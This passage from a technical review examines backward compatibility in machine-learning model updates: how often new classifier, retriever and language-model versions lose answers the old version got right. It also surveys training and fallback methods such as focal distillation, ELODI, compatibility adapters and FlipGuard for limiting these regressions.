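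Cacioli also ran a permutation test, shuffling the version labels 1,000 times and recounting the changes each time. For Qwen, the threshold for beating chance was 299 questions in either direction. The 306 improvements just passed, but the 254 deteriorations did not. For Llama, the threshold was 229, and Cacioli reports that 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations passed. These counts conflict with his percentages for the full test, which work out at 220 and 206 questions, both below the threshold.

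Failing this test may not mean much, however. Both thresholds are close to what would result if a coin toss decided whether each changed question improved or deteriorated. If the shuffling worked this way, it tested whether the changes leaned in one direction, not whether they were real.

Sheng and Lu cover more updates but ran each model only once, with greedy decoding. They counted flips while trying to predict them from signals inside the models. The table gives their flip rates as a share of the old version's correct answers. All the models are open-weight and have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

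| Test | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 29.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 41.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K (simpler math) | 2.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| MATH (harder math) | 5.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 12.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
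| MBPP (code) | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.9% |

The share of problems that the old version solved but the new version failed ranges from 2.6% to 55.2%. The lowest rate is for Qwen 3 on GSM8K, where the old version had already solved about nine problems in ten. The highest is for Mistral 0.3 on MATH, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points but the new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved. A user who had learned which problems the old Mistral could solve, and expected the new one to solve them too, would have been wrong about more than half of them.

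High rates on GPQA are less alarming because guessing gets about 25% of its questions right and the old versions got only about 30%. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which the next version would not reliably repeat and users could hardly have learned to rely on. The code results are based on small numbers, with only 10 to 17 flips per update on HumanEval.

Llama 3.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 1.6 points in Cacioli's runs but fell by 0.6 in Sheng and Lu's, which used a different sample of questions and a different way of answering. In both studies, the new version did worse than the old one on about a tenth of all questions. Such comparisons require answers from both versions, so they can't detect an unannounced change in a hosted model unless someone has saved its earlier answers.

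An AI product can also lose correct answers when its language model stays the same. Many systems first use a retriever, a search component that finds passages for the model to read. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a long-established keyword-matching method, with three newer retrievers on three sets of questions. In every comparison, the new retriever found a relevant passage for more questions than BM25 did, but it missed some questions for which BM25 had found one. The new retrievers lost 8.6% to 37.5% of BM25's successes when only the top passage counted, and 1.9% to 12.4% when the top ten counted.

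Few of these losses affected the final answer. When Irankhah and Arif gave a language model the passages for 424 retrieval flips, 15% to 21% of the flips, depending on the retriever, turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In most other cases the model had already been wrong with BM25's passages. Of the 79 cases where it had been right, it became wrong in 76. A count of flips in one component can therefore greatly overstate how many correct answers users lose, though losing an answer they depended on is no less harmful.

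### Why the count is not the harm

C and both flip rates count every lost answer equally, but a lost answer only hurts a user who would have accepted it. In the readmission example, all 20 flips fall on elderly patients, for whom the doctor accepts the model's advice, so she makes 20 new errors. If the 20 flips were spread evenly over the 950 patients that the old model got right, about 8 would fall on elderly patients. The other 12 would fall on younger patients, whom she judges herself, and would do no harm. If all 20 fell on younger patients, she would make no new errors. C is about 0.98 in all three cases.

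Concentrated flips are not always worse in the long run, because users can learn errors that follow a simple pattern, as the CAJA players did. Flips concentrated among trusted cases cause the doctor more trouble at first, while 8 scattered errors among 400 elderly patients may cause less each month but continue indefinitely.

Srivastava and colleagues show that a good overall score can hide severe failures on particular inputs. They updated a system for reading printed characters by training it on five times as much data, some of it mislabeled, as when human labelers confuse the letter "o" with the digit "0". Accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, and C was 0.89. But accuracy on the digit "0" fell from 89% to 10%, and on the lowercase letter "l" from 77% to 17%. The digit "0" was one of 62 characters but accounted for 19% of the negative flips.

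A company might use such a system to search receipts for fake brand names like "Nlke", spelled with an "l". The researchers estimated that the update raised the chance of misreading this name from 55% to 86%, so it would make fraud detection worse even though it improved character recognition overall. Accuracy on the capital "Z" also fell from 79% to 21%, although none of the simulated labeling mistakes involved that letter.

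Checking accuracy separately for each category does not always reveal the problem either. The same researchers simulated an update to a system that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, in which many reviews that mentioned comedy were mislabeled. At some levels of mislabeling, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies. The problem was visible in the flipped reviews. At one such level, 59.5% of them were about comedies, compared with 20% when the labels were clean.

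## Training classifiers to keep what the old version got right

Ordinary retraining breaks answers that the old version got right because the old version plays no part in it. A developer trains a classifier by adjusting its weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model is on the training examples. For a yes-or-no question the usual choice is the log loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to "yes", and y is 1 when the correct answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", then:

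L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Log loss is about 0.1 when a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Bansal and colleagues point out that this loss depends only on the correct answer and the new model's confidence. An error that users have worked around for a year therefore counts as much as one they have never seen.

Yan and colleagues found on ImageNet that equally accurate models can make errors on different inputs. A developer can therefore try to train a model that is about as accurate but keeps more of the old version's correct answers. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2019, mostly for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list.

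### A penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which they call dissonance:

New loss = L + λ · D

The developer sets λ, the weight of the dissonance D. When λ is zero, training is ordinary. The researchers tried three versions of D. In the formulas below, h1 is the old model, h2 is the new one, and 1(h1 is right) equals 1 if the old model is right on the example and 0 otherwise.

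| Version | Dissonance | Examples it applies to | What it pulls the new model towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-error | 1(h1 is right) · L(correct answer, h2) | Those the old model got right | The correct answer |
| Imitation | L(h1's output, h2) | All | The old model's probabilities |
| Strict imitation | 1(h1 is right) · L(h1's output, h2) | Those the old model got right | The old model's probabilities |

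Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the old model gave it a probability of 0.6, so it was right but unsure. The new-error version pushes the new model's probability towards 1, while both imitation versions pull it towards 0.6. If the old model was wrong, giving "yes" only 0.2, the new-error and strict versions have no effect, but plain imitation pulls the new model towards the old mistake.

The new-error version weights each training example by 1 + λ if the old model got it right and by 1 otherwise. Beyond ordinary training, it needs only the old model's answer on each example, and it does not slow the finished model.

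To measure how compatibility affects performance, the researchers retrained logistic-regression classifiers for reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths with many values of λ. They plotted each new model's ROC score against its compatibility score. The curve starts out nearly flat, so a developer can recover many of the old correct answers with almost no loss of performance. The curve falls steeply in its second half, where each further gain in compatibility lowers performance more. It probably has this shape because many models have similar accuracy. At first, training can find one that agrees more with the old version and performs about as well, but eventually more agreement requires giving up some of what the model learned from the new data.

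The new-error version gave the best curve on all three tasks. Bansal and colleagues explain that imitation relies on the old model's probabilities being accurate and well calibrated, and those of their old model, trained on 200 examples, were neither. How far along the curve to go depends on how much disruption harms users and how easily they can learn the new errors. A developer could reasonably give up some accuracy where wrong answers are penalized as heavily as in CAJA, but the flat part of the curve is probably enough where the penalties are small.

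### Focal distillation

Yan and colleagues tried the same reweighting on image classifiers as a baseline. When they retrained a small network (ResNet-18) on ImageNet, the reweighting cut negative flips only from 6.4% to 5.7% of all test images. They suspect that a λ large enough to have much effect makes the network memorize the training examples.

They turned to distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. An old classifier's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet categories carry much more information than the fact that it was right. Their method, *focal distillation*, weights this imitation towards the old model's correct answers:

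New loss = L + λ · sum over examples of [α + β · 1(h1 is right)] · distance(h2's output, h1's output)

One distance they used is half the squared difference between the two models' logits, the raw scores a classifier gives each category before turning them into probabilities. With α = 1 and β = 5, examples the old model got right count six times as much as the rest. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary distillation.

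The table shows the results for these settings when the researchers trained the same small network twice. The old version had an error rate of 30.24%. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Training of the new version | Error rate | Negative flips (share of all images) | Positive flips (share of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Reweighting only | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
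| Ordinary distillation (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| Old model's correct answers only (α = 0, β = 1) | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 20) | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by 0.18 points. Training the new model to imitate the old one only where the old one was right worked much worse. The researchers attribute this to the new model needing to learn from the old one's behavior on every example before it can reproduce the correct part. Raising β to 20 made everything worse, so pushing the new model harder to match the old one does not always make it more compatible.

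The results also held, less strongly, for a real upgrade, in which the team replaced the small network with a larger one (ResNet-50). Focal distillation cut negative flips from 4.9% to 2.9% of images, while the error rate rose from 25.9% to 26.3%. Simple reweighting cut flips to 3.8% and lowered the error rate to 24.4%. But on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, reweighting raised the error rate from 41.1% to 45.5% and negative flips from 7.8% to 11.1%.

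Bansal's team found that imitating the old model worked worse than reweighting, while Yan's team found that it worked better in most cases. The quality of the old models probably explains the difference. Bansal's were far weaker than the new ones, whereas Yan's were trained on the full data set and had more worth copying.

### Starting from a rule against negative flips

A developer would ideally like a rule that forbids negative flips altogether. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, began from this rule for classifiers of text and showed that it leads back to distillation:

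1. Minimize the training loss, subject to a negative flip rate of zero.
2. No training method can guarantee zero, so allow a rate up to some limit C.
3. The flip rate still can't guide training, because a tiny change to the weights usually flips no answer at all. Replace it with a smooth stand-in, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old one's.
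4. Turn the limit into a penalty, using a standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation. The result is the ordinary loss plus a weighted distillation term.

Setting a limit on disruption and setting the weight of a penalty are therefore two ways to make the same choice. In their experiments, the researchers applied the penalty only to examples where the model was making a negative flip at that point in training.

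They tested it on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, using versions of BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018. They compared distillation with an *ensemble*, a group of models whose answers the developer combines, here by a majority vote of five models. The figures are averages over the seven tasks.

| Update | Measure | Ordinary | Distillation | Ensemble |
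|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new random seed | Negative flips (share of all inputs) | 4.31% | 2.99% | 1.90% |
| Same model, new random seed | Accuracy | 84.1% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| Larger model | Negative flips (share of all inputs) | 4.57% | 2.91% | 3.63% |
| Larger model | Accuracy | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.7% |

Here the methods did not reduce accuracy on average, but their results varied a lot by task. For the larger model, more than half of distillation's gain comes from one task, RTE, which has only about 300 test examples. On MNLI, which has 9,800, negative flips fell only from 3.95% to 3.76%, and in the same-model update they rose from 3.56% to 4.32%.

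Flips are also common when the output has many connected parts, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that changing the random seed alone produced negative flips on at least 1.55% of inputs, and that in some updates about 30% of the new version's errors were ones the old version had not made.

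### Averaging many models into one

Ensembles reduce negative flips even though nobody trains the new ensemble to resemble the old one. Yan and colleagues separately trained two ensembles of 16 small networks on ImageNet and compared them. Only 1.7% of images were negative flips, and the error rate was 26.0%, about four points lower than a single network's. However, the developer has to run all 16 networks for every image, and together they have 187 million parameters, compared with 12 million for a single network.

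Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, explain why averaging helps. Networks with the same design but different random starting points give somewhat different logits for the same image, scattered around a common mean. A flip happens when the gap between the old and new logits is large enough to change which category comes top. If the developer averages m networks in each version, this gap follows approximately a normal distribution:

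Gap between old and new logits ~ Normal(μ_new − μ_old, (Σ_new + Σ_old) ÷ m)

Here μ is the mean for each design and Σ measures the scatter. With 16 networks, the typical random gap is a quarter as large as with one. If both versions have the same design, their means are equal and the flip rate falls towards zero as m grows. If the designs differ, some difference between the means remains, and the flip rate levels off above zero. This fits the BERT results, where the ensemble did better than distillation when the model stayed the same and worse when the new model was larger.

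To avoid running several networks after release, Zhao and colleagues train one network to reproduce the average logits of an ensemble with the same architecture, a method they call ELODI. Training penalizes differences from that average only for the categories with the highest logits, because the wrong category the new model picks in a flip usually ranked high in the old model too. They train both the old and the new version this way, though they state that the method also works when the old model had ordinary training. For the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, they report 29% fewer negative flips than earlier methods. The method requires training a group of extra networks for each version.

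Another approach averages the weights of the old and new models. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) address the common case in which a company retrains a model on newly arrived data. Their example is a voice assistant that misunderstands a request it used to handle. They train the new model, then set each weight to a value between its old and new ones. They report fewer negative flips without losing the new model's gain in accuracy, and the combined model takes no more compute to run than either version. They also tried giving some weights more importance than others and averaging several new models. The method requires both versions to have the same architecture, since otherwise the weights don't match up.

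### When an update adds new categories

The methods above reduce negative flips much less when an update also adds new categories. Yan's team saw this when they trained an old model on 500 ImageNet categories and a new one on all 1,000. With ordinary training, 8.1% of the test images from the original categories were negative flips, and focal distillation only reduced this to 7.1%.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trace the problem to the *margin*, the difference between the correct category's logit and that of its closest rival. Adding categories leaves less space between them, so margins shrink and small changes are enough to flip an answer. For example, it is hard to add dogs to a classifier that already recognizes cats.

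Their remedy adds a fixed bonus k to the logits of the new categories during training. Suppose the new model gives a photograph's correct, old category a logit of 5.0 and its closest new category 4.5. With a bonus of 1.5 the new category's logit counts as 6.0, so the photograph counts as an error until the correct category leads by more than 1.5. After training the developer removes the bonus, and the old categories keep their wider lead. The drawback is that the new categories learn less, because the bonus did part of the work for them. The researchers therefore add two focal distillation terms, one from the old model and one from a separate model with ordinary training on all the categories:

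New loss = L with bonus k + λ · distillation from the old model + λ · distillation from the separate new model

They also reran the older methods on the same update, from 500 to 1,000 categories, using ResNet-18 throughout. The old model had an error rate of 25.6% on its 500 categories.

| Method | Error rate, old categories | Error rate, all categories | Negative flips (share of old-category images) |
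|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.4% | 32.9% | 9.2% |
| Reweighting only | 26.2% | 33.2% | 7.2% |
| Focal distillation on probabilities | 27.7% | 32.7% | 8.1% |
| Focal distillation on logits | 28.0% | 34.7% | 7.6% |
| ELODI | 27.3% | 32.1% | 7.6% |
| Margin preserving, probabilities | 24.7% | 32.8% | 6.1% |
| Margin preserving, logits | 25.5% | 34.1% | 6.0% |

Ordinary training raised the classifier's error on the categories its users already had from 25.6% to 28.4%. Only the margin-preserving models avoided this increase. They removed about a third of the negative flips, and the version that distills probabilities did so without lowering overall accuracy. Focal distillation removed only 12% to 17%, depending on the distance measure, compared with 64% in Yan's test, where the update kept the same data and categories. The choice of method depends on what the update changes.

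When the new model was also larger (ResNet-50), margin preserving reduced negative flips from 6.1% to between 3.5% and 3.8%. ELODI reduced them only to 4.3% but had the lowest error rate over all categories. Margin preserving needs one extra model, while the ELODI rerun needed eight. However, the developer has to find a suitable bonus for each data set. The researchers used a bonus of 4 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and 1.5 for ImageNet.

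### Losing resistance to attack

An update can also break protection against attackers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a model, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) count a *robustness negative flip* when, with changes kept within a fixed limit, their attack fools the new model but not the old one.

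One study compared seven published image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, using 2,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When a classifier was replaced with one that resisted attacks better on average, about 2% to 6% of the images still lost the protection the old classifier had given them. A company that updates its malware detector could likewise let through a disguised program that the old version caught.

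They then fine-tuned the replacement models in ten such updates, using focal distillation and two methods that include adversarial examples in training. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with simply swapping the models. Robust error is the share of images that the model misclassifies under attack.

| Method | Test error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
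|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | −4.6 | −1.6 | +15.1 | +11.1 |
| Focal distillation on adversarial examples | −2.6 | −1.1 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Robustness-congruent training | −1.6 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

By the usual measures, focal distillation gave the best results, with fewer errors and fewer negative flips. But it badly damaged resistance to attack, raising robust error from 41% to 84% in the worst case. The researchers did not test fine-tuning without distillation, so some of this damage may come from fine-tuning on ordinary images rather than from imitating the old model.

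The paper's own method, robustness-congruent training, trains a model to imitate the stronger new model on all inputs, and to imitate the old model only on adversarial examples the old model classified correctly. It avoided most of the damage but barely reduced the number of images that lost protection. A developer who checked only accuracy and negative flips would have chosen the least secure of the three.

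### Keeping old mistakes

Training a new model to resemble the old one can preserve its mistakes and slow progress. Yan's figures support this objection. In the update to a larger network, ordinary training corrected the old version's errors on 9.3% of images and introduced new errors on 4.9%. Focal distillation introduced fewer errors (2.9%) but also corrected fewer (6.8%). When the network stayed the same size, the model trained with focal distillation kept 93% of the old version's errors, compared with 79% after ordinary training.

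CAJA's payoffs can illustrate when this exchange is worthwhile. Suppose a player knew exactly when to trust the old version. Until she notices the update, focal distillation saves her about 0.4 cents a round, because she accepts fewer wrong answers and would ignore the new version's corrections anyway. Once she has learned when to trust the new version, only overall accuracy affects her payoff, and focal distillation costs her about 0.02 cents a round. At that rate, about 20 rounds after relearning cancel the savings from one round before it. Preserving the old version's correct answers is therefore worthwhile where users adapt slowly or updates are frequent, but causes a small permanent loss where users adapt quickly.

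Several of the methods also avoid copying the old model's mistakes directly. Reweighting pushes the new model only towards correct answers. With Yan's larger network, it fixed slightly more of the old model's errors than ordinary training did and introduced fewer new ones, but its failure on iNaturalist makes it a risky default. Zhao and colleagues argue that ELODI avoids copying old mistakes because it targets an ensemble of the new design instead of a particular old model. Ricci and colleagues counter the old model's influence with a second teacher model that covers all the categories. In their rerun, ELODI had fewer negative flips and a lower overall error rate than ordinary training.

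Angioni and colleagues prove that limiting new errors does not stop a model from improving with more data. Its expected error still approaches that of the best model that respects the limit, and the gap shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples. If the limit rules out the most accurate model, more data will not make up the difference in accuracy.

### From flips to users

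Researchers almost always measure success by flips and accuracy, not by whether people make better decisions. Bansal and colleagues did study people, but they set Marvin's errors directly rather than by training with a dissonance term. The belief that such training helps users therefore combines the finding that compatible updates helped players with the separate finding that dissonance makes updates more compatible.

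A method's value depends on which flips it removes as well as how many. Yan's team found that focal distillation removed flips at about the same rate whether the model's confidence on an image was high or low. Zhao's team found that ensembles mostly removed flips on images that were not close to the borderline between categories. Users may be more likely to trust a system on clear cases than on borderline ones. If so, the flips that ensembles remove would be the more harmful kind, but neither team tested this.

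Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tried to protect the cases that each user actually meets. They split the training examples into four groups and weighted them separately:

New loss = (1 − λ) · (a · all examples + b · this user's examples) + λ · (c · all examples the old model got right + d · this user's examples the old model got right)

Each of the weights a, b, c and d is either 0 or 1. The researchers trained a model for every useful combination and used held-out data to pick the best one for each user. They scored each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against compatibility, so a 20% improvement means the developer has better tradeoffs between the two to choose from, not that the model gives 20% more correct answers.

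They tested the method on two sets of online learning records, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. The average improvement over Bansal's unpersonalized loss was 22.7% in one set and 21.3% in the other, and one student's gain exceeded 300%. The median gain among the ten students in each set was much smaller, about 10% in the first and 4% in the second, and three students in each set ended up worse off. When the researchers personalized for groups instead of individuals, the average gain was 12.7% for predicting income and 4.7% for predicting reoffending.

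Personalization tended to help most when a student's records differed a lot from everyone else's, at least in the first data set. A doctor who sees mainly elderly patients might benefit for the same reason. But the model made predictions about the students in the experiment, who did not rely on its advice, and the loss accounts for which cases a user sees, but not which answers she trusts. The method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble her past ones. Martinez and colleagues made this true by shuffling each student's records, but a hospital could not do that for a doctor who moves to a children's ward.

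## Limiting regressions in language models

Methods that protect a classifier's old answers assume that each input has one right label and that both versions choose from the same list of labels. Most requests to a language model don't fit these assumptions. For example, there are many ways to write a good summary of the same text. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) scored summaries by how many words they shared with a human-written one, and counted a negative flip whenever the new version scored lower. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the average score rose slightly, from 32.1 to 32.3, but 49% of the summaries counted as negative flips. Many of these were probably differences in wording that no reader would mind.

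Models used as judges can differ on whether an updated model's answers are worse. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used three automatic judges to compare a newly trained model's answers with its predecessor's. The judges rated 56%, 40% and 24% of the new answers as worse.

Random word choice also produces some flips by chance, which is why Cacioli had each model answer every question ten times.

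A new training method can change a model's behavior across a whole task. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models label texts as toxic or non-toxic. OpenAI had trained the newer one with a different method, based on human feedback. Its accuracy was 12 percentage points higher on comments from the Civil Comments platform but 17 points lower on discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub. About 96% of the comments were non-toxic, compared with 57% of the discussions, so the newer model may have labeled fewer texts toxic.

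### A compatibility adapter

Companies often fit a language model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of a general base model. When the base model changes, they have to train the adapter again, and the new combination loses some answers that the old one got right. Echterhoff and colleagues add a step to this retraining:

1. Train an adapter for the task on the old base model, and another on the new base model with the same data.
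2. Copy the new adapter and continue training it. This copy becomes the *compatibility adapter*.
3. At each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training answers, check whether the copy's most probable next token is correct. If it is, pull the copy towards the new model's probabilities. If it is wrong, pull it towards the old model's.

With w equal to 1 where the copy is wrong and 0 elsewhere, the loss is:

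Loss = average over tokens of [w · distance(old model, copy) + (1 − w) · distance(new model, copy)]

Focal distillation in classifiers instead gives more weight to examples that the old model got right. Echterhoff and colleagues tried a similar rule on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. It removed 20% of the negative flips in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, compared with 34% for their own rule and 26% for imitating the old model everywhere.

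Their rule can also copy the old model's mistakes. The researchers count this as an advantage because a user may have learned to cope with a particular wrong answer, and a different one would disrupt her. They therefore also report a broader regression rate that includes switches from one wrong answer to another.

The table shows how much the compatibility adapter changed the rate of negative flips compared with ordinary retraining. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, and in SAMsum, it summarizes conversations.

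| Update | HellaSwag | PIQA | GSM8K (math) | SAMsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | −41% | −34% | −11% | −16% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | −39% | −29% | −9% | −22% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | +8% | −2% | −29% | −27% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | −5% | −1% | −2% | −18% |

The paper's reported reduction of up to 40% comes from one update on one task, where flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions. The similar result for Vicuna is not independent evidence, because that update also changes the base model from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The adapter helped most when the old and new models were about equally accurate, as they often are when releases are frequent.

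Accuracy on HellaSwag also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, which left fewer errors that could be flips. But flips fell by 41% while errors fell by 24%, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the drop in flips. Every variant in the comparison of rules used the old model, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from the extra training itself.

The method works badly when the old model is weak. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, and training its successor to behave more like it lowered the successor's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%. The method also assumes that both versions split text into the same tokens, which rules out updates such as Llama 2 to Llama 3. Finally, it needs training data with correct answers for each task. A company with one summarizing feature can supply that, but the provider of a general chatbot can't supply it for everything users ask.

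### Protecting old answers during post-training

Providers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes training it towards answers that people prefer. This stage can also cause flips. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that listed some questions when asked for the toughest in the world, but became evasive after preference training.

Their method, FlipGuard, adds a penalty that applies only when the new model's answer is worse than the old one's:

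New loss = preference loss + γ · 1(the answer has become worse) · distance(old output, new output)

The preference method determines how training detects a worse answer, or flip. PPO uses a reward model to score each answer the new model generates, so a flip occurs when the old model's answer scores higher by more than a small margin. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, so a flip occurs when the new model gives the better answer a lower probability than the old model did.

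The researchers tested both methods on four datasets with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, an average of 35% of answers became worse after ordinary preference training, 31% with plain distillation from the old model and 24% with FlipGuard. However, the old model was the version from just before preference training, which no user had learned to rely on. The experiment shows that the penalty can reduce regressions during post-training, but it does not compare two releases.

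Training a language model on a new subject can make it fail questions it previously answered correctly. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the test examples went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed.

To limit such losses, they had a frozen copy of the old model write practice questions and answers for four known tasks, then mixed these with the new training data. They measured the effect on four tasks that the practice material did not cover. When they trained Qwen3-4B to classify the stance of a text, ordinary training lowered average accuracy on those tasks by 4.3 points. With the practice material, accuracy rose by 1.1 points, and the model learned the new task equally well. In the medical experiment,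 models of three sizes still lost between 4% and 11% of their previously correct answers on the uncovered tasks.

Practice examples can reduce a model's gains on the new subject when they replace examples from it. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical examples with practice ones, the gain on medical questions fell from 1.2 points to 0.5.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered at least as much. A 1.7-billion-parameter model kept 97% of its correct answers on the uncovered tasks at the lowest rate and 82% at a rate 30 times higher, while gaining slightly less on the new task. These figures are averages of only two runs, and gains at the rates in between varied a lot.

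*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) sets an explicit limit on how many correct answers an update may lose. The update teaches a model to choose "none of the above" when a multiple-choice question about an image has no valid answer. A small classifier uses the model's scores for the first token of its answer to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang picks the threshold using a separate set of questions, so that the loss of correct answers on that set stays within the limit.

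The table gives the results for a model with 3 billion parameters. The losses come from 5,626 answerable questions.

| Method | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.6% | – |
| Budget of zero | 61.9% | 0 |
| Budget of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 |
| Same classifier, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 |
| Ordinary training to abstain | 87.5% | 140 |

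The budget lets a developer see how much existing users would lose with each further gain in caution. It is only a target, and with a budget of 1%, the actual loss on the test questions was 1.24%. The method also can't fix any of the model's old errors, while ordinary training to abstain corrected 33 of them.

It is unclear whether any major laboratory counts negative flips before it releases a model. Sheng and Lu write that developers judge each release almost entirely by average accuracy, and Echterhoff and colleagues, most of them at Apple, describe similar priorities. Neither paper cites a laboratory's statement about its own release checks.

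### Predicting flips while the model runs

A developer who can't prevent flips might still detect them as they happen and send those inputs to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested which signals could identify flips, using the five updates whose flip rates they had measured and a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

| Signal | What it measures | Models it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the chosen option, or average log-probability of the tokens in a longer answer | One |
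| Logit margin | Gap between the scores of the two leading options | One |
| Attention entropy | How widely the model's attention spreads over the input | One |
| Output divergence | Difference between the two versions' probabilities for the options | Both |
| Likelihood drift | Difference in how probable the two versions make the same written answer | Both |
| Token divergence | Difference between their probabilities for the next token, averaged over an answer | Both |
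| Representation drift | Difference between their internal states on the same text | Both |

The baseline was the new model's confidence, and the test was whether another signal improved on it. The ROC score measured how well each signal ranked flips, answers that went from correct to wrong, above answers that stayed correct. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85. On the harder math problems it scored only 0.57 to 0.68, and likelihood drift added 0.06 to 0.08 in three of the five main updates. Likelihood drift and token divergence helped most often on code, where a fluent and confident program can still fail its tests. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

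These scores cover only questions that the old model got right, and when a user asks something new, nobody knows in advance whether the old model would have got it right. On all MMLU-Pro questions, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, and the score for output divergence fell from nearly perfect to between 0.67 and 0.77. If the old answer was right, any different choice is a flip by definition, but nobody can tell from a disagreement alone which version is wrong.

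Sheng and Lu then simulated a fallback that sent the riskiest 10% of inputs to the old model. The table compares the new model's confidence with one signal that uses both versions (token divergence for Qwen and Gemma, likelihood drift for Llama). Choosing inputs at random would have caught about 10% of the flips.

| Update and test | Flips caught, both versions | Change in accuracy, both versions | Flips caught, confidence |
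|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | −0.3 points | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP (code) | 30.8% | 0.0 points | 15.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval (code) | 29.4% | +1.8 points | 0.0% |

Accuracy can stay flat or fall because the fallback also discards correct answers from the new model. The only clear gain was in the Gemma case, where the fallback recovered 5 of 17 lost answers and discarded about 2 other correct ones. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

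Any fallback requires the provider to keep two models running, and Sheng and Lu do not report what this costs. Echterhoff and colleagues note that holding both versions of a large model in memory is often infeasible. The extra computation depends on which signal triggers the fallback. If the signal is confidence, the new model answers every request and the old one answers a tenth of them again, for a total of about 110 answers per 100 requests. The signal that worked for Gemma compares the two versions on the old model's answer, so both models have to answer every request.

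A fallback switches between two models' error boundaries based on a signal users can't see. Someone who knew the old model well would get back some of the answers she relied on, but might find the combined system harder to learn. The experiment did not include users.

### Testing prompts when the model changes

Customers who build products on a hosted model can use few of these methods, because they usually can't see its weights or internal states. They can adjust their prompts and run regression tests, a fixed set of checks that software engineers repeat after each change to make sure that whatever worked before still works.

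Ma and colleagues showed in 2023 why customers need regression tests. They paired five GPT-3.5 models to simulate ten possible updates, and tried four prompts for detecting toxic text on two datasets. Accuracy fell in 59% of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset, and 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. For 64% of these, the model gave the same label in 20 repeated runs, so the losses were not confined to borderline cases.

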